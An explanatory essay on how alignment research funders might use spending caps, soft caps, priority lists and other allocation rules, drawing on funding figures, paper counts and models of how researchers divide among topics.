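# Caps, rotating priority lists and sunset clauses in alignment grantmaking

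## Why a funder might limit or move its support for a research topic

Alignment researchers try to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as people intend, without harmful side effects. The UK government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, describes the field in similar terms. Its many topics include interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people can no longer check unaided.

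A funder that supports several topics has to divide its money among them. It can judge each proposal separately and accept whatever totals result, or it can set rules in advance that partly determine how much each topic gets. Research councils and foundations in other sciences have tried such rules, so most of the evidence about them comes from outside alignment.

### Who pays for alignment research

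Most funders publish figures only for AI safety as a whole, which also includes policy work and protection against misuse. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder and draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post by its staff, puts its expected AI grants for 2026 at about $1 billion. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a table of funders whose compiler calls many entries best guesses, lists about $400 million in 226 grants from Coefficient Giving for 2025, roughly 70% of what the listed funders gave. A limit that Coefficient Giving sets on a topic therefore comes close to a limit for the whole field, while a cap at a small fund may do little more than change which funder pays for the work.

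The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises giving for the investor Jaan Tallinn, plans to distribute $20–40 million in 2026, part of it for climate and animal welfare. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mainly supports academics. According to the bulletin, it made 27 safety grants worth $10 million in 2025. The bulletin's guess for 2026 is $20 million.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to serve individuals and very small projects, is closing. It has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, starts with about $1 million and expects most grants to stay below $150,000.

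Governments and AI companies also fund alignment research. *The Alignment Project* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the first round of its Alignment Project fund, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The money came from a coalition that includes Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Companies also employ their own alignment teams and support outside work through the AI Safety Fund, a fund of over $10 million according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, may soon give more than any of these funders except Coefficient Giving. The bulletin's estimate for 2026 is $250 million, though this also covers biosecurity and cybersecurity.

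These sources can fund the same grantee. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund among the supporters of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. If one of them capped a topic FAR.AI works on, the others could make up the difference.

### How a grant round runs

A round usually opens with a public request for proposals, which lists the topics a funder wants to support and invites applications. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes the process for its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025. Applicants first send an eligibility statement and an expression of interest, and the institute draws up a shortlist within two to four weeks. Shortlisted applicants then take about two weeks to write a full application with help from a member of the institute's research staff.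 The institute decides within four weeks of receiving the full application. Work begins after both sides sign an agreement, and the institute normally pays monthly in arrears against milestone reports.

That makes eight to ten weeks from first application to decision. Bigger rounds take longer. The institute published *Announcing the Alignment Project* on 30 July 2025, and the first awards followed on 20 February 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund allows six to eight months. Its evaluators assess applications in parallel tracks, and the fund sets a budget range for each track before anyone reads the applications. For 2026, the ranges are $10–20 million for the main track and $2–4 million each for the freedom and fairness tracks.

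Coefficient Giving relies less on calls for proposals. Its staff describe three sources of grants: proposals that come in, renewals for past grantees, and new organisations that staff design and then find a founder for. They have shifted effort towards creating new organisations, and closed a request for proposals to free up time for it. How a funder finds its grantees affects how every rule below would work. A funder can apply a cap with only a record of its spending by topic, but it needs a pool of comparable proposals to run a lottery, and a priority list is most useful when researchers can read it and respond. Experience from research councils that run open competitions is a weaker guide for a funder that recruits its grantees one by one.

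### The four rules

A spending cap is an upper limit, in money or as a share of a budget, on what a funder gives to one topic in a period. A funder can also use a soft cap, which means a higher quality bar or a tie-break rule against the topic in place of a fixed limit. A set-aside does the reverse: it reserves part of the budget for one topic and so guarantees that topic a minimum. *Example: out of $50 million a year, interpretability may receive at most $15 million.*

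A rotating priority list names the topics a funder favours and changes on a schedule that the funder announces in advance. *Example: scalable oversight heads the list for 2027 and 2028, and another topic takes its place in 2029.*

A sunset clause ends funding for a direction on a set date unless someone decides to renew it. Under a scheduled review the default runs the other way, and funding continues after the assessment unless someone decides to stop it. *Example: a programme on scalable oversight closes at the end of 2030 unless the board votes to extend it.*

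A partial lottery is a random draw among proposals that reviewers have found good enough to fund. It replaces fine distinctions between proposals near the funding line, the rank or score below which a funder stops paying. For example, if reviewers approve 40 of 120 proposals and the budget covers 15, a draw picks the 15. A lottery affects topics only indirectly, by giving an approved proposal on an unfashionable topic the same chance as one on a fashionable topic.

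### Why researchers may crowd one topic

If researchers spread themselves sensibly across topics, a funder has little reason to interfere. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), built a simple model of when they do. In the model, there are several approaches to one problem, and n people working on an approach succeed with probability p(n). This probability rises with n but flattens, because the twentieth person adds less than the second. If an approach succeeds, everyone on it shares the credit equally, so each person's expected credit is p(n)/n. Researchers who want credit move to approaches where their expected credit is larger, until it is equal across approaches.

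A planner who wants the problem solved compares the gain from adding one more person, p′(n), across approaches. Moving someone from an approach where this gain is smaller to one where it is larger raises the total chance of success. The planner stops moving people when the gain is the same for every approach.

Suppose twenty researchers face a problem that exactly one of two approaches can solve. Approach A is right with probability 0.8 and approach B with probability 0.2, and n people working on the right approach solve the problem with probability n/(n + 5). The chance p(n) that n people working on a given approach solve the problem is therefore 0.8n/(n + 5) for A and 0.2n/(n + 5) for B. Because only one approach can work, the total chance of success is the sum of the chances for A and B.

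| How the researchers divide | On A | On B | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone joins the likelier approach | 20 | 0 | 64.0% |
| Researchers follow credit: p(n)/n is 0.033 on both | 19 | 1 | 66.7% |
| A planner decides: p′(n) is 0.01 on both | 15 | 5 | 70.0% |

Kitcher was especially interested in the difference between the first row and the second. If researchers each backed the approach most likely to work, they would all choose A, but ambition leads at least one of them to try B, the long shot. A funder will care more about the difference between the second row and the third, because four of the nineteen people on A would do more good on B.

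A cap of fifteen people on A would produce the planner's result. But a cap of ten gives 66.7 per cent, the same as no cap, and anything tighter does worse than no cap. To choose a useful cap, the funder has to know roughly what the curves look like, and for alignment topics it can only guess.

Michael Strevens answered Kitcher in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) by pointing out that scientific credit goes almost entirely to whoever makes a discovery first. Researchers who pursue a long shot may therefore succeed and still get little credit, because the favourite succeeded sooner. This pushes researchers towards the favourite. A planner wants the same push when a second solution adds nothing, because work on the long shot is then wasted whenever the favourite also succeeds.

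In a second example, giving credit only for the first success brings researchers' self-interested choices closer to the planner's. Approaches A and B succeed independently, with probabilities 0.2√n and 0.1√n, where n is the number of people working on that approach. If both succeed, either is equally likely to come first. If every success earned full credit, sixteen people would choose A and four B, and the chance of at least one solution would be 84 per cent. If only the first success earned credit, the split would be nineteen to one and the chance 88 per cent. The planner would put all twenty on A, for a chance of 89 per cent.

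How far this should reassure an alignment funder depends on the problem. Because only one approach can be right in the first example, nobody loses a race to the other approach, and the priority rule doesn't move any of the nineteen people. A second success may also be valuable in alignment, since a developer would want several safeguards that fail in different ways. In both models, the scientific community gives out the credit. But in a field with one dominant funder, researchers also have reason to follow that funder's preferences, so the crowding may start with the grantmakers.

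### Fixed rules or case-by-case judgement

One argument for fixed rules is that researchers can plan around them. A group that learns in 2026 that its topic will lose priority in 2029 has three years to finish its work or switch topics. Researchers get no such notice when a funder decides case by case. In February 2026 the UK government announced that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer, but the UK AI Security Institute now says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. As with any rule, a published schedule would have helped applicants only if the funder had felt bound by it.

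Rules also save time for alignment funders, which are short of staff. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) estimates, with low confidence, that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. During his two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw plausible proposals fail or sit in a queue because no one had time to evaluate them properly. Once a funder has defined its topics, a cap takes little time to apply, although someone still has to check each proposal against the quality bar.

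Not everyone accepts that grantmakers are in short supply. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* who has evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund named five organisations that could use another $10 million, and observed that the fund's temporary evaluators move millions after a month or two of work. The post's author replied that such groups may be looking for other donors, may have no further use for money that clears Coefficient Giving's bar, or may be waiting for someone to investigate them. The two sides seem to differ mostly over how much investigation a grant needs. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, had said in an earlier comment that when his team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent proposals ready to fund. If good proposals are scarce, a cap on a popular topic can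 leave money unspent.

A funder might also set limits to reduce the influence of fashion and lobbying. The field is small enough that many applicants know the people who decide. A reader of *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the Long-Term Future Fund's closing notice, expected much of the remaining money to go to friends and former colleagues of the evaluators, and thought this acceptable so long as everyone recognised it. Hazell found most applicants honest but noticed that people behave differently towards someone who directs money. If the funder sets a limit before applications arrive, applicants have less to argue about, though they can still press for a favourable definition of the topic.

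The argument for relying on grantmakers' judgement is that they can use knowledge that no rule contains. They can ask for a different budget, tie the second half of a grant to milestones, or urge an applicant to attempt something larger. Hazell's main example is a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme whose first cohort had five fellows and which now takes around a hundred at a time. Selecting by topic would not have picked out this project. However, grantmakers chose the example themselves, and Hazell adds that many of the best cases are too sensitive to publish. A commenter on the recruitment post cited a grant he thought looked terrible in hindsight, Coefficient Giving's early grant to OpenAI.

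A funder also loses its managers' judgement when they leave, but a rule can stay in place. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund closed it when they stepped back, partly because its record reflected their own judgement and a new team had not yet earned the reputation attached to its name.

Critics have also questioned the quality of grantmakers' judgement. In 2025 the head of an AI policy group that several of these funders had turned down raised the issue on the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of the field's funding debate takes place. He checked the public profiles of grantmaking staff at five AI safety funders and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. He blamed this for evaluations he considered informal and opaque. He wanted funders to publish scored criteria and let grantmakers depart from them if they gave written reasons. One grantmaker had told him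 that applicants would optimise for the score. When a fund manager doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, the critic responded with scoring sheets from ordinary foundations.

The replies in the comments were mainly about hiring. One commenter wrote that few competent people want to make grants full time, and that a part-timer takes as long to vet as a full-time employee but does perhaps a quarter of the work. Suspicion of self-dealing keeps salaries down, and managers are even harder to assess. These replies explain why funders have not hired from outside, but they barely address the proposal for written criteria.

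The critic's evidence is also incomplete, since a lack of outside experience does not show that the grants were bad. He conceded that there is almost no feedback in AI governance on which grants worked. That is a reason to distrust grantmakers' confidence in their picks, and equally the confidence of anyone who sets a cap.

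## Dividing the field into topics and counting who funds them

A funder that caps interpretability at $15 million of a $50 million budget has to decide which grants count as interpretability. It also needs a rough idea of what everyone else spends on the topic to judge whether $15 million is too much or too little. Alignment has no agreed list of topics and no complete record of grants, and existing counts differ enough to change which topics look crowded.

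### Broad and narrow topics

One of the most detailed lists is the Shallow Review of technical AI safety, an annual survey by the consultancy Arb Research. Its 2025 edition sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas. According to the review's *Methodology*, the work in an agenda may share a method, an aim, or just a circle of leaders and collaborators, and the same paper can appear under several agendas.

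Seventy topics are too many for spending caps. If a funder divided $50 million a year equally among them, each would get about $700,000, which one large university grant could use up. Narrow topics also make the caps easy to evade. When the budget for one method of decomposing a model's internal activity runs out, an applicant can describe the same project as a different method.

A cap on a broad topic can restrict work that the funder never meant to limit. The review's heading for research on the inside of models has 14 entries. Sparse coding, which breaks a model's activity into separate concepts, had 44 outputs in a year, while causal abstraction, which tests whether a model carries out a particular procedure, had three. Under a single cap, causal abstraction would compete for money with sparse coding, the topic the funder wanted to limit.

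How finely to divide the field depends on what the topics are for. A commenter on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a database of papers, wanted adversarial robustness (how well models withstand inputs designed to make them fail) split into several kinds of attack. That would help someone looking for papers, but a budget topic has to be big enough to hold several of the funder's larger grants.

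Any list of topics also goes out of date. For 2025, the review team replaced its top-level division between control and understanding with one between black-box and white-box methods, and it expects to adapt the list again. Some topics leave the list because industry absorbs them, as it did with training on human feedback. A funder can prepare for such changes by giving each grant a narrow label and setting caps on groups of labels. If it later changes the groups, it can recalculate how much each new group received in earlier years.

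### Proposals that fit two topics

In January 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $1 million over two years for a Harvard group, according to Longterm Wiki's *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research*. This grant adds $1 million to the interpretability total if the funder assigns it all to the first topic named, or about $333,000 if the funder splits it equally among the three topics. If the funder counts the full amount under each topic, the $1 million grant adds $3 million to the combined totals.

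A funder's own programme labels don't always show which topic a grant supports. Longterm Wiki's *Sincxpress Education — Mechanistic Interpretability Course Development* records a grant for an online course on reverse-engineering neural networks. Open Philanthropy placed the grant under capacity building, so anyone who added up its AI research grants would miss it.

Assigning each grant to one main topic is the simplest method and the easiest to check, but it gives applicants a reason to emphasize whichever topic still has money. Splitting grants by percentage weakens that incentive, but someone then has to defend the percentages. Under either method, the funder's staff should assign the labels, using boundary rules that they publish before applications open.

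### Money, people or papers

Money is the natural unit for a cap because the funder controls it directly, but the funder needs a rule for assigning multi-year grants to years. A two-year grant of $1 million can count as $1 million in the year of the award or as $500,000 in each year. Under the first method, a topic may reach its cap one year and look almost unfunded the next.

Grant counts are a poor measure of work that companies fund themselves. The Shallow Review estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means repeatedly adjusting a model's behaviour through training. Most of the industry funds this work, yet the two entries under that name list only 18 outputs in total. The topic would therefore be one of the biggest in the field by headcount but a small one by number of grants or papers.

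Papers are easier to count than staff, but researchers in some topics rarely submit to conferences. One example is AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely from systems that may be trying to subvert their safeguards. The review lists 22 outputs on control, including blog posts and preprints, for the year to November 2025. A tracker of three large machine-learning conferences lists nine control papers for 2019 to 2026. A funder who relied on the conferences alone could mistake a difference in publishing habits for neglect.

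### Two counts of conference papers

The tracker covers every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026, except those at NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted 55,794 papers by title and abstract into four categories: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. It then assigned each of the 2,328 safety papers to one of 17 topics.

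A second count appeared in November 2026 in *Whose Safety?*, which Silva (2026) wrote with Serena Oduro. It classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 to examine how rarely safety research deals with harm to Black communities. Two newer DeepSeek models sorted the papers in two stages. The first picked out 3,172 possible safety papers, and the second removed those in which safety was only a minor topic, leaving 2,182.

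| Topic | Conference tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28.2%) | 761 (34.9%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (19.6%) | 398 (18.2%) |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find failures) | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (8.5%) | 124 (5.7%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7.0%) | 113 (5.2%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
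| All safety papers | 2,328 | 2,182 |

A funder that considered a topic crowded above 30% of papers would restrain interpretability on Silva's figures and leave it alone on the tracker's.

Part of the difference may come from the years covered. In Silva's data, interpretability and the related topic of monitoring fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, and 999 of the tracker's papers date from 2026. But the years alone probably can't explain the difference, because if interpretability made up 34.9% of the tracker's papers up to 2025, its share would have to drop to about 19% in 2026 to produce the tracker's overall share.

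The counts also depend on what qualifies as safety research. Silva counts interpretability work as safety, even on toy models, if it gives general insight into how models reason. Robustness counts as safety for language models and agents, but as reliability for narrow vision models. These rules may explain why adversarial robustness was the tracker's largest topic from 2020 to 2022, while interpretability and monitoring made up more than half of Silva's 34 safety papers from 2020. Silva also included seven conferences that were not in the tracker and removed the side-note papers. Nobody has published a breakdown of how much each choice contributes to the disagreement.

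The shares for red-teaming and adversarial robustness differ widely between the two counts, but their combined share is 25.1% in the tracker and 25.2% in Silva's data. The two projects apparently found about the same proportion of work on attacks and defences but divided it between the two topics differently. A funder that merged the topics would avoid this discrepancy.

Agreement between the counts is weaker evidence than it looks, because both used the same family of models and largely the same papers. For 2023, both started from 6,619 papers at the three conferences they share. Silva's check with Google's Gemma, a model from another family, is more informative. The two models put 85% of the papers compared in the same broad topic group, so using Gemma instead would have moved about one in seven to another group.

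A different definition of safety would change the totals far more. Silva matched papers with an earlier classification by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who count most work on robustness and uncertainty as safety. Of 1,882 papers they had classified as safety, Silva's first stage classified only 27% the same way. ETO's *How we define AI safety* also uses a broad definition, which covers research on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal side effects in real use. A funder should therefore treat a topic's share of the field as a range, and define the field before looking at the shares.

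### How much research one funder reaches

Coefficient Giving accounted for roughly 70% of the listed funders' grants in 2025, but its share of the research is much smaller. The tracker's search of about 2,300 safety papers for known safety organisations and funders found Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, in the acknowledgements of 120 (about 5%). The Long-Term Future Fund appeared in 10. Of the 954 papers from 2026 with retrievable text, 150 (16%) had an identified link to a safety organisation or funder on the tracker's list.

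The true figure is probably higher. The search covered only organisations on a chosen list, and only first-page affiliations and the first part of the acknowledgements, so it could miss a mentor thanked in an appendix. The conferences also leave out workshop papers, preprints and reports, which make up much of the output of specialist safety groups. But a link doesn't mean the funder could have stopped the work. A researcher may thank a foundation for a fellowship but have a university salary that would have paid for the same paper.

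Even if the search missed half the links, about two-thirds of the 2026 papers would have no connection to the organisations on the list. A cap at the largest funder could therefore change what specialist nonprofits work on without much changing the number of interpretability papers. This gives a funder worried about crowding less reason to act on the topic's total, but it can still use a cap to stop its own grants from adding to work that universities and companies would do anyway.

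### How much grant money has interpretability received?

A database of the field's history, published in July 2026, records $1.04 million in grants for interpretability. Its author compiled 323 events, including 79 itemised grants worth $764 million, and compared each topic's grants with the number of preprints found by a keyword search. Interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as its funding would predict at the field's average ratio of papers to dollars. A funder who trusted this figure would raise spending on interpretability rather than cap it.

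Grant records don't match the database's total for this topic. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research* (2024) lists a single grant of $1,095,017, which is more than that total. The grant supports work by professor David Bau, for whom Open Philanthropy had earlier recommended $562,128. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) lists another $116,072, and its *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* lists $737,000, though that grant also covered course materials and a mentorship programme.

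Longterm Wiki's copies of grant records add two more grants. *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research* lists $743,500 from April 2025, and *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research* lists $230,000. If the other figures in the database's calculation stay the same, the gap between papers and money shrinks as follows.

| Grants counted as interpretability | Total | Papers relative to the field's average |
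|---|---|---|
| The database's own total | $1.04 million | 37 times |
| The four grants on Open Philanthropy's pages | $2.51 million | 15 times |
| The same, plus Stanford and Leap Labs | $3.48 million | 11 times |
| The same, plus the whole Harvard grant | $4.48 million | 9 times |

These totals are minimums, because they don't come from a complete search for grants. They support the direction of the database's claim, but not the factor of 37. The database probably undercounts, because its 79 grants are a small part of what funders have made. Manifund, an online grantmaking platform, reports that Coefficient Giving's AI fund alone listed 189 grants in 2025, worth $324.3 million.

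Investors' money makes an even larger difference. The database separately records $50 million of venture capital for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and leaves it out of the comparison because investors expect a return. If the comparison included venture capital for every topic, interpretability would be close to the field's average. Including it is reasonable for measuring a topic's total resources, but misleading for judging whether a university group can get a grant, since Goodfire's investors won't fund one.

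The database's figure for evaluations, about $97 million, overstates funding for the topic. About two-thirds of it is programme budgets in Canada, Australia and the EU, some of which cover a whole national institute for several years. Not all of that money will go to evaluations, and governments may not yet have spent it. The paper counts also depend heavily on the choice of search terms. Removing "interpretability" on its own as a search term cut that topic's total severalfold.

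### Displacement

Displacement is the offsetting of one funder's change when other funders move their money in response. Suppose a topic receives $10 million a year, $3 million of it from one funder. If that funder halves its spending, the topic loses 15% of its money when the others stand still, 7.5% when they replace half of the cut, and nothing when they replace all of it. In general, the topic loses

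s × c × (1 − d),

where s is the funder's share of the topic's money, c the fraction of its spending that it cuts, and d the fraction of the cut that others replace.

Other funders can more easily make up all of a small funder's cut than all of a large one's. In the example, the other funders would have to raise their $7 million by about 21%. If the first funder had been giving $7 million, the same halving would remove $3.5 million, and the others would have to more than double their $3 million.

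If a cap leads one funder to move $1.5 million from interpretability to control, and a second responds by moving the same amount the other way, total funding for each topic stays the same. The cap has then failed if the first funder wanted less interpretability research, but succeeded if it wanted to diversify its own portfolio.

Funders may also imitate each other, which makes d negative. If others think a cap means a topic has become less promising and withdraw another $750,000, the loss in the first example grows from 15% to 22.5%.

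There is little direct evidence on which response is more common. Michael Dickens reviewed the field for the research group Rethink Priorities and left out technical safety research, partly because it already had more money than policy work and several funders were looking for neglected technical topics. This kind of reasoning produces displacement, but Dickens was advising on priorities, not making grants, and said he had not seriously tried to estimate the totals.

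With applicants' permission, Open Philanthropy could share their applications with more than 20 other philanthropists who wanted to hear about grants it recommended. These donors could fund a good proposal that Open Philanthropy did not, or follow its recommendations. Each gave far less than Open Philanthropy and was interested in only a narrow subset of proposals, so they could not have made up for a large cut in its funding.

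The biggest sudden loss of a funder came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, stopped paying. The July database lists $18.7 million in named AI safety grants from the fund that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving rose from $18.1 million in 2022 to $42.3 million in 2023, then fell to $24 million, which would fit a temporary effort to fill the gap. But Open Philanthropy's grants to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on control and had received $6.6 million from FTX, fell from $10.7 million to $5.3 million. Both changes may have had other causes. The collapse of a fund is also a poor guide to the effects of a planned cap, because other funders knew that FTX's grantees were in trouble but might never notice that one topic had reached its limit.

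### Common applications and pooled funds

Funders can respond to each other only if they can see what the others are doing. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, an April 2026 announcement of a public database of funding opportunities, says that each new funder has to piece together the same picture because no shared, structured source exists. The database's makers have an interest in describing the problem as serious, but the missing interpretability grants support their claim. They plan to publish organisations' current funding needs and let donors discuss them. This would show who is asking for money, but it would give totals by topic only if funders also entered what they had awarded.

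Evaluators for a pooled fund can see how much a round would give each topic before the money goes out, and could adjust their recommendations. One such fund, Lightcone Commons, was announced in 2026. It combines money from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others, and plans four rounds a year. Its evaluators would still not see most of the field's grants. The first round is worth around $20 million, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, while Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving is allocating $1 billion in 2026 to catastrophic risks, a category wider than AI.

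Totals drawn from public grant lists can miss large grants and count pooled money twice. Manifund warns that Coefficient Giving's database omits a $160 million grant announced in July 2026, about half of everything its AI fund listed for 2025. OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution to the Alignment Project is part of the project's budget, so adding OpenAI's giving to the project's awards counts that money twice.

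A funder could get better figures by asking every applicant to list its current and pending grants, with the source, amount, dates and topic of each. FAR.AI's answer would have shown four funders supporting the same organisation. The answers would still not cover groups that never apply to the funder, including the companies' own teams.

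## Capping what is spent on one topic

A funder that has defined its topics can cap spending on one of them at a fixed sum or a share of the budget. Once the topic reaches that limit, the funder rejects even strong proposals. It can instead use a soft cap, such as a higher quality bar or a tie-break rule, for a topic that has already received a lot. A higher bar still lets it fund exceptional work, and a tie-break rule counts the topic against a proposal only when another is equally good.

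### Fixed sums and shares of the budget

If the cap is a fixed sum, staff stop making awards on the topic once they reach it. The sum stays the same when the budget grows, so the topic's share of the budget shrinks until someone raises the cap. A percentage cap adjusts automatically, but the funder has to specify what it is a percentage of.

Suppose a funder has $20 million and caps interpretability at 30%, but receives only $7 million of proposals good enough to fund on other topics. If the cap is 30% of the money available, interpretability can receive $6 million, and $7 million stays unspent. If the cap is 30% of the money awarded, interpretability can receive only $3 million of a $10 million total, and half the budget stays unspent.

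Other topics gain nothing in either case, because every good proposal on them is already funded. Capping spending on a popular topic helps neglected ones only if they have good proposals that would otherwise go unfunded.

When grants run for several years, a new cap cuts new awards by a larger share than it cuts total spending. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, awards its standard grant for three to five years. In any year, about three-quarters of its grantees are receiving money it had already promised, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Institutes of Health (NIH)* (2019). If a topic receives $12 million a year and three-quarters of that goes to continuing grants, only $3 million is left for new ones. A cap of $10 million would cut the total by a sixth but new awards by two-thirds, to $1 million. A funder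 can avoid this by phasing in the cap as old grants end.

Someone also needs the power to make exceptions. The cap is only advice if programme staff can exceed it whenever they like a proposal, but a good applicant may wait months if every exception has to go to the board. One compromise is to let staff exceed the cap by a small amount if they give written reasons, and deduct the excess from the next year's cap. NIH has a similar, limited power. According to its *Update on the Office of AIDS Research*, the office may transfer up to 3% of AIDS funds, in consultation with NIH's director, after Congress has set the year's budget.

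Applicants can get round either kind of limit by relabelling their work. The clearest example comes from money that Congress reserved for Alzheimer's disease, which gave researchers a reason to join the topic. In 2018 it included $414 million in new funds, as much as some of NIH's smaller institutes receive in total. A scientist who studied ageing told the journal *Science* that nearly everyone he knew was adding the disease's name to grant applications. That is one person's impression, and NIH wanted some of the change, since its ageing institute was trying to attract researchers from other fields. But ageing and Alzheimer's disease overlap enough that many projects fit under either name, and alignment topics overlap at least as much. Under a cap on interpretability, a team that looks for signs of deception inside a model could call its project monitoring.

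Funders can make relabelling harder if they define a topic by what a project must do. Open Philanthropy (2025) set several such requirements in the guide to research areas that accompanied its call for technical safety proposals. A project on unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model, qualifies only if the researchers check whether an attacker with full access to the model could recover the knowledge. A robustness project must improve a single model. If it relies on a second model to watch the first, it belongs under control evaluations. Open Philanthropy wrote these rules to get the research it wanted, but they would also stop an applicant from moving a proposal to another heading just by changing the title.

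### Higher bars and tie-breaks

A funder can raise the minimum score for proposals on a topic as it spends more on that topic. For example, it might fund interpretability proposals that score at least 7 out of 10 until the topic has received $5 million, then require an 8 until $10 million and a 9 after that. Relabelling still helps a middling proposal, but an excellent one can get funded without it. Staff can quietly get around the minimum by scoring a favourite more generously, so the people who score proposals should not know how close the topic is to the next increase.

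The order in which applications arrive also matters. Open Philanthropy assessed applications to its 2025 call as they came in. If its bar had depended on how much each topic had already received, a proposal sent in March could have succeeded while an equally good one sent in May failed. A funder can prevent this by ranking all the applications in a round together. Open Philanthropy did hold most applications that arrived after the April deadline to a higher standard, but it did so regardless of topic.

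NIH's experience suggests how much the bar for funding can vary when a funder divides its money in advance. Each of its institutes has a separate budget, and many set their own funding line. In 2018, success rates ranged from 10.3% at the nursing institute to 34.8% at the centre for translational science, which works on turning discoveries into treatments. The quality of applications may differ between institutes, so success rates don't measure the bars exactly, but with a gap this wide, some proposals that failed at one institute would probably have succeeded at another. Institute directors can reduce the problem by funding proposals beyond the line.

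A tie-break rule is the mildest form. Reviewers rank proposals on quality and consider topic only to break ties, so the effect depends on how often ties occur. The rule never applies if the panel has to put every proposal in strict order, but several proposals near the funding line may tie if it scores in whole numbers. A funder that wants a stronger effect can treat small differences in score as ties, though a panel that dislikes the rule can avoid it by finding some difference in quality. Applicants have little reason to relabel their proposals, because few of them will be in a tie.

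### Declining value curves

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process limits spending without a threshold. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant organisation, showing how much they value the next dollar at each level of funding. Software then hands out the money in small steps, each time to the organisation where the next dollar has the highest value.

Suppose the value of further money starts at 10 for organisation A, 8 for B and 5 for C, and falls by 1 for every million dollars an organisation receives. The software would divide two different budgets as follows.

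| Budget | To A | To B | To C | Value of further money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $5 million | $3 million | nothing | 5 |
| $11 million | $6 million | $4 million | $1 million | 4 |

Organisation A never reaches a ceiling, but each million makes the next harder to justify. When the budget grows, C receives money without anyone having to revise a limit.

The fund's curves show the value of funding each organisation rather than each topic, which can lead it to overfund a topic. Suppose A and B do much the same interpretability work, so that the value of further money for either starts at 10 and falls by 1 for every $1 million the two receive together. The best division of $8 million is then $6.5 million for A and B combined and $1.5 million for C. With separate curves, A and B received the whole budget. Evaluators can correct for this by lowering B's curve when they expect A to get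 money, but they have to notice the overlap. A funder that wanted to limit spending on each topic would also draw a curve for each topic's total.

Evaluators can change their curves after discussing applications. Donors draw similar curves for the evaluators, which determine how much money is allocated according to each evaluator's judgement. Donors can also adjust the final amounts. The process favours organisations that at least one evaluator rates very highly over those that everyone finds acceptable. An evaluator who loves a topic can therefore keep it funded after colleagues come to consider it crowded.

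If a funder has no topics, an applicant gains nothing by renaming a project but might gain by splitting its organisation. If A became two groups and an evaluator gave each a curve that starts at 10, together they would receive about $6.7 million of the same $8 million, up from $5 million.

### Open Philanthropy's 2025 call

In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy steered applicants without fixed limits. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 research areas, an average of $1.9 million each. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million.

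A fixed cap would have fitted this call badly. A 15% cap per area would have been $6 million, so one $5 million grant would have left only $1 million for the rest of the area. Fitting four of the largest grants into one area would have required a cap of half the call. A bigger budget doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because grants grow too. A 15% cap on Coefficient Giving's expected AI grants in 2026 would be about $150 million, less than the single $160 million grant it announced in July.

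The funder can reduce the effect of large grants by spreading each grant over the years it covers, averaging the cap over three years, or leaving general support for organisations outside the cap. If it chooses the last option, a grantee could use its general budget for the capped topic.

Open Philanthropy marked research areas instead of setting limits. A star meant it was especially eager to fund an area, and a dagger meant proposals would face a high bar. It advised researchers considering several areas to avoid those with daggers and, ideally, choose a starred one.

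| Group of areas | Starred | Unmarked | Dagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on models and defences against them | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Deception and other sophisticated misbehaviour | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Transparency, including interpretability | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 1 | 1 | 0 |
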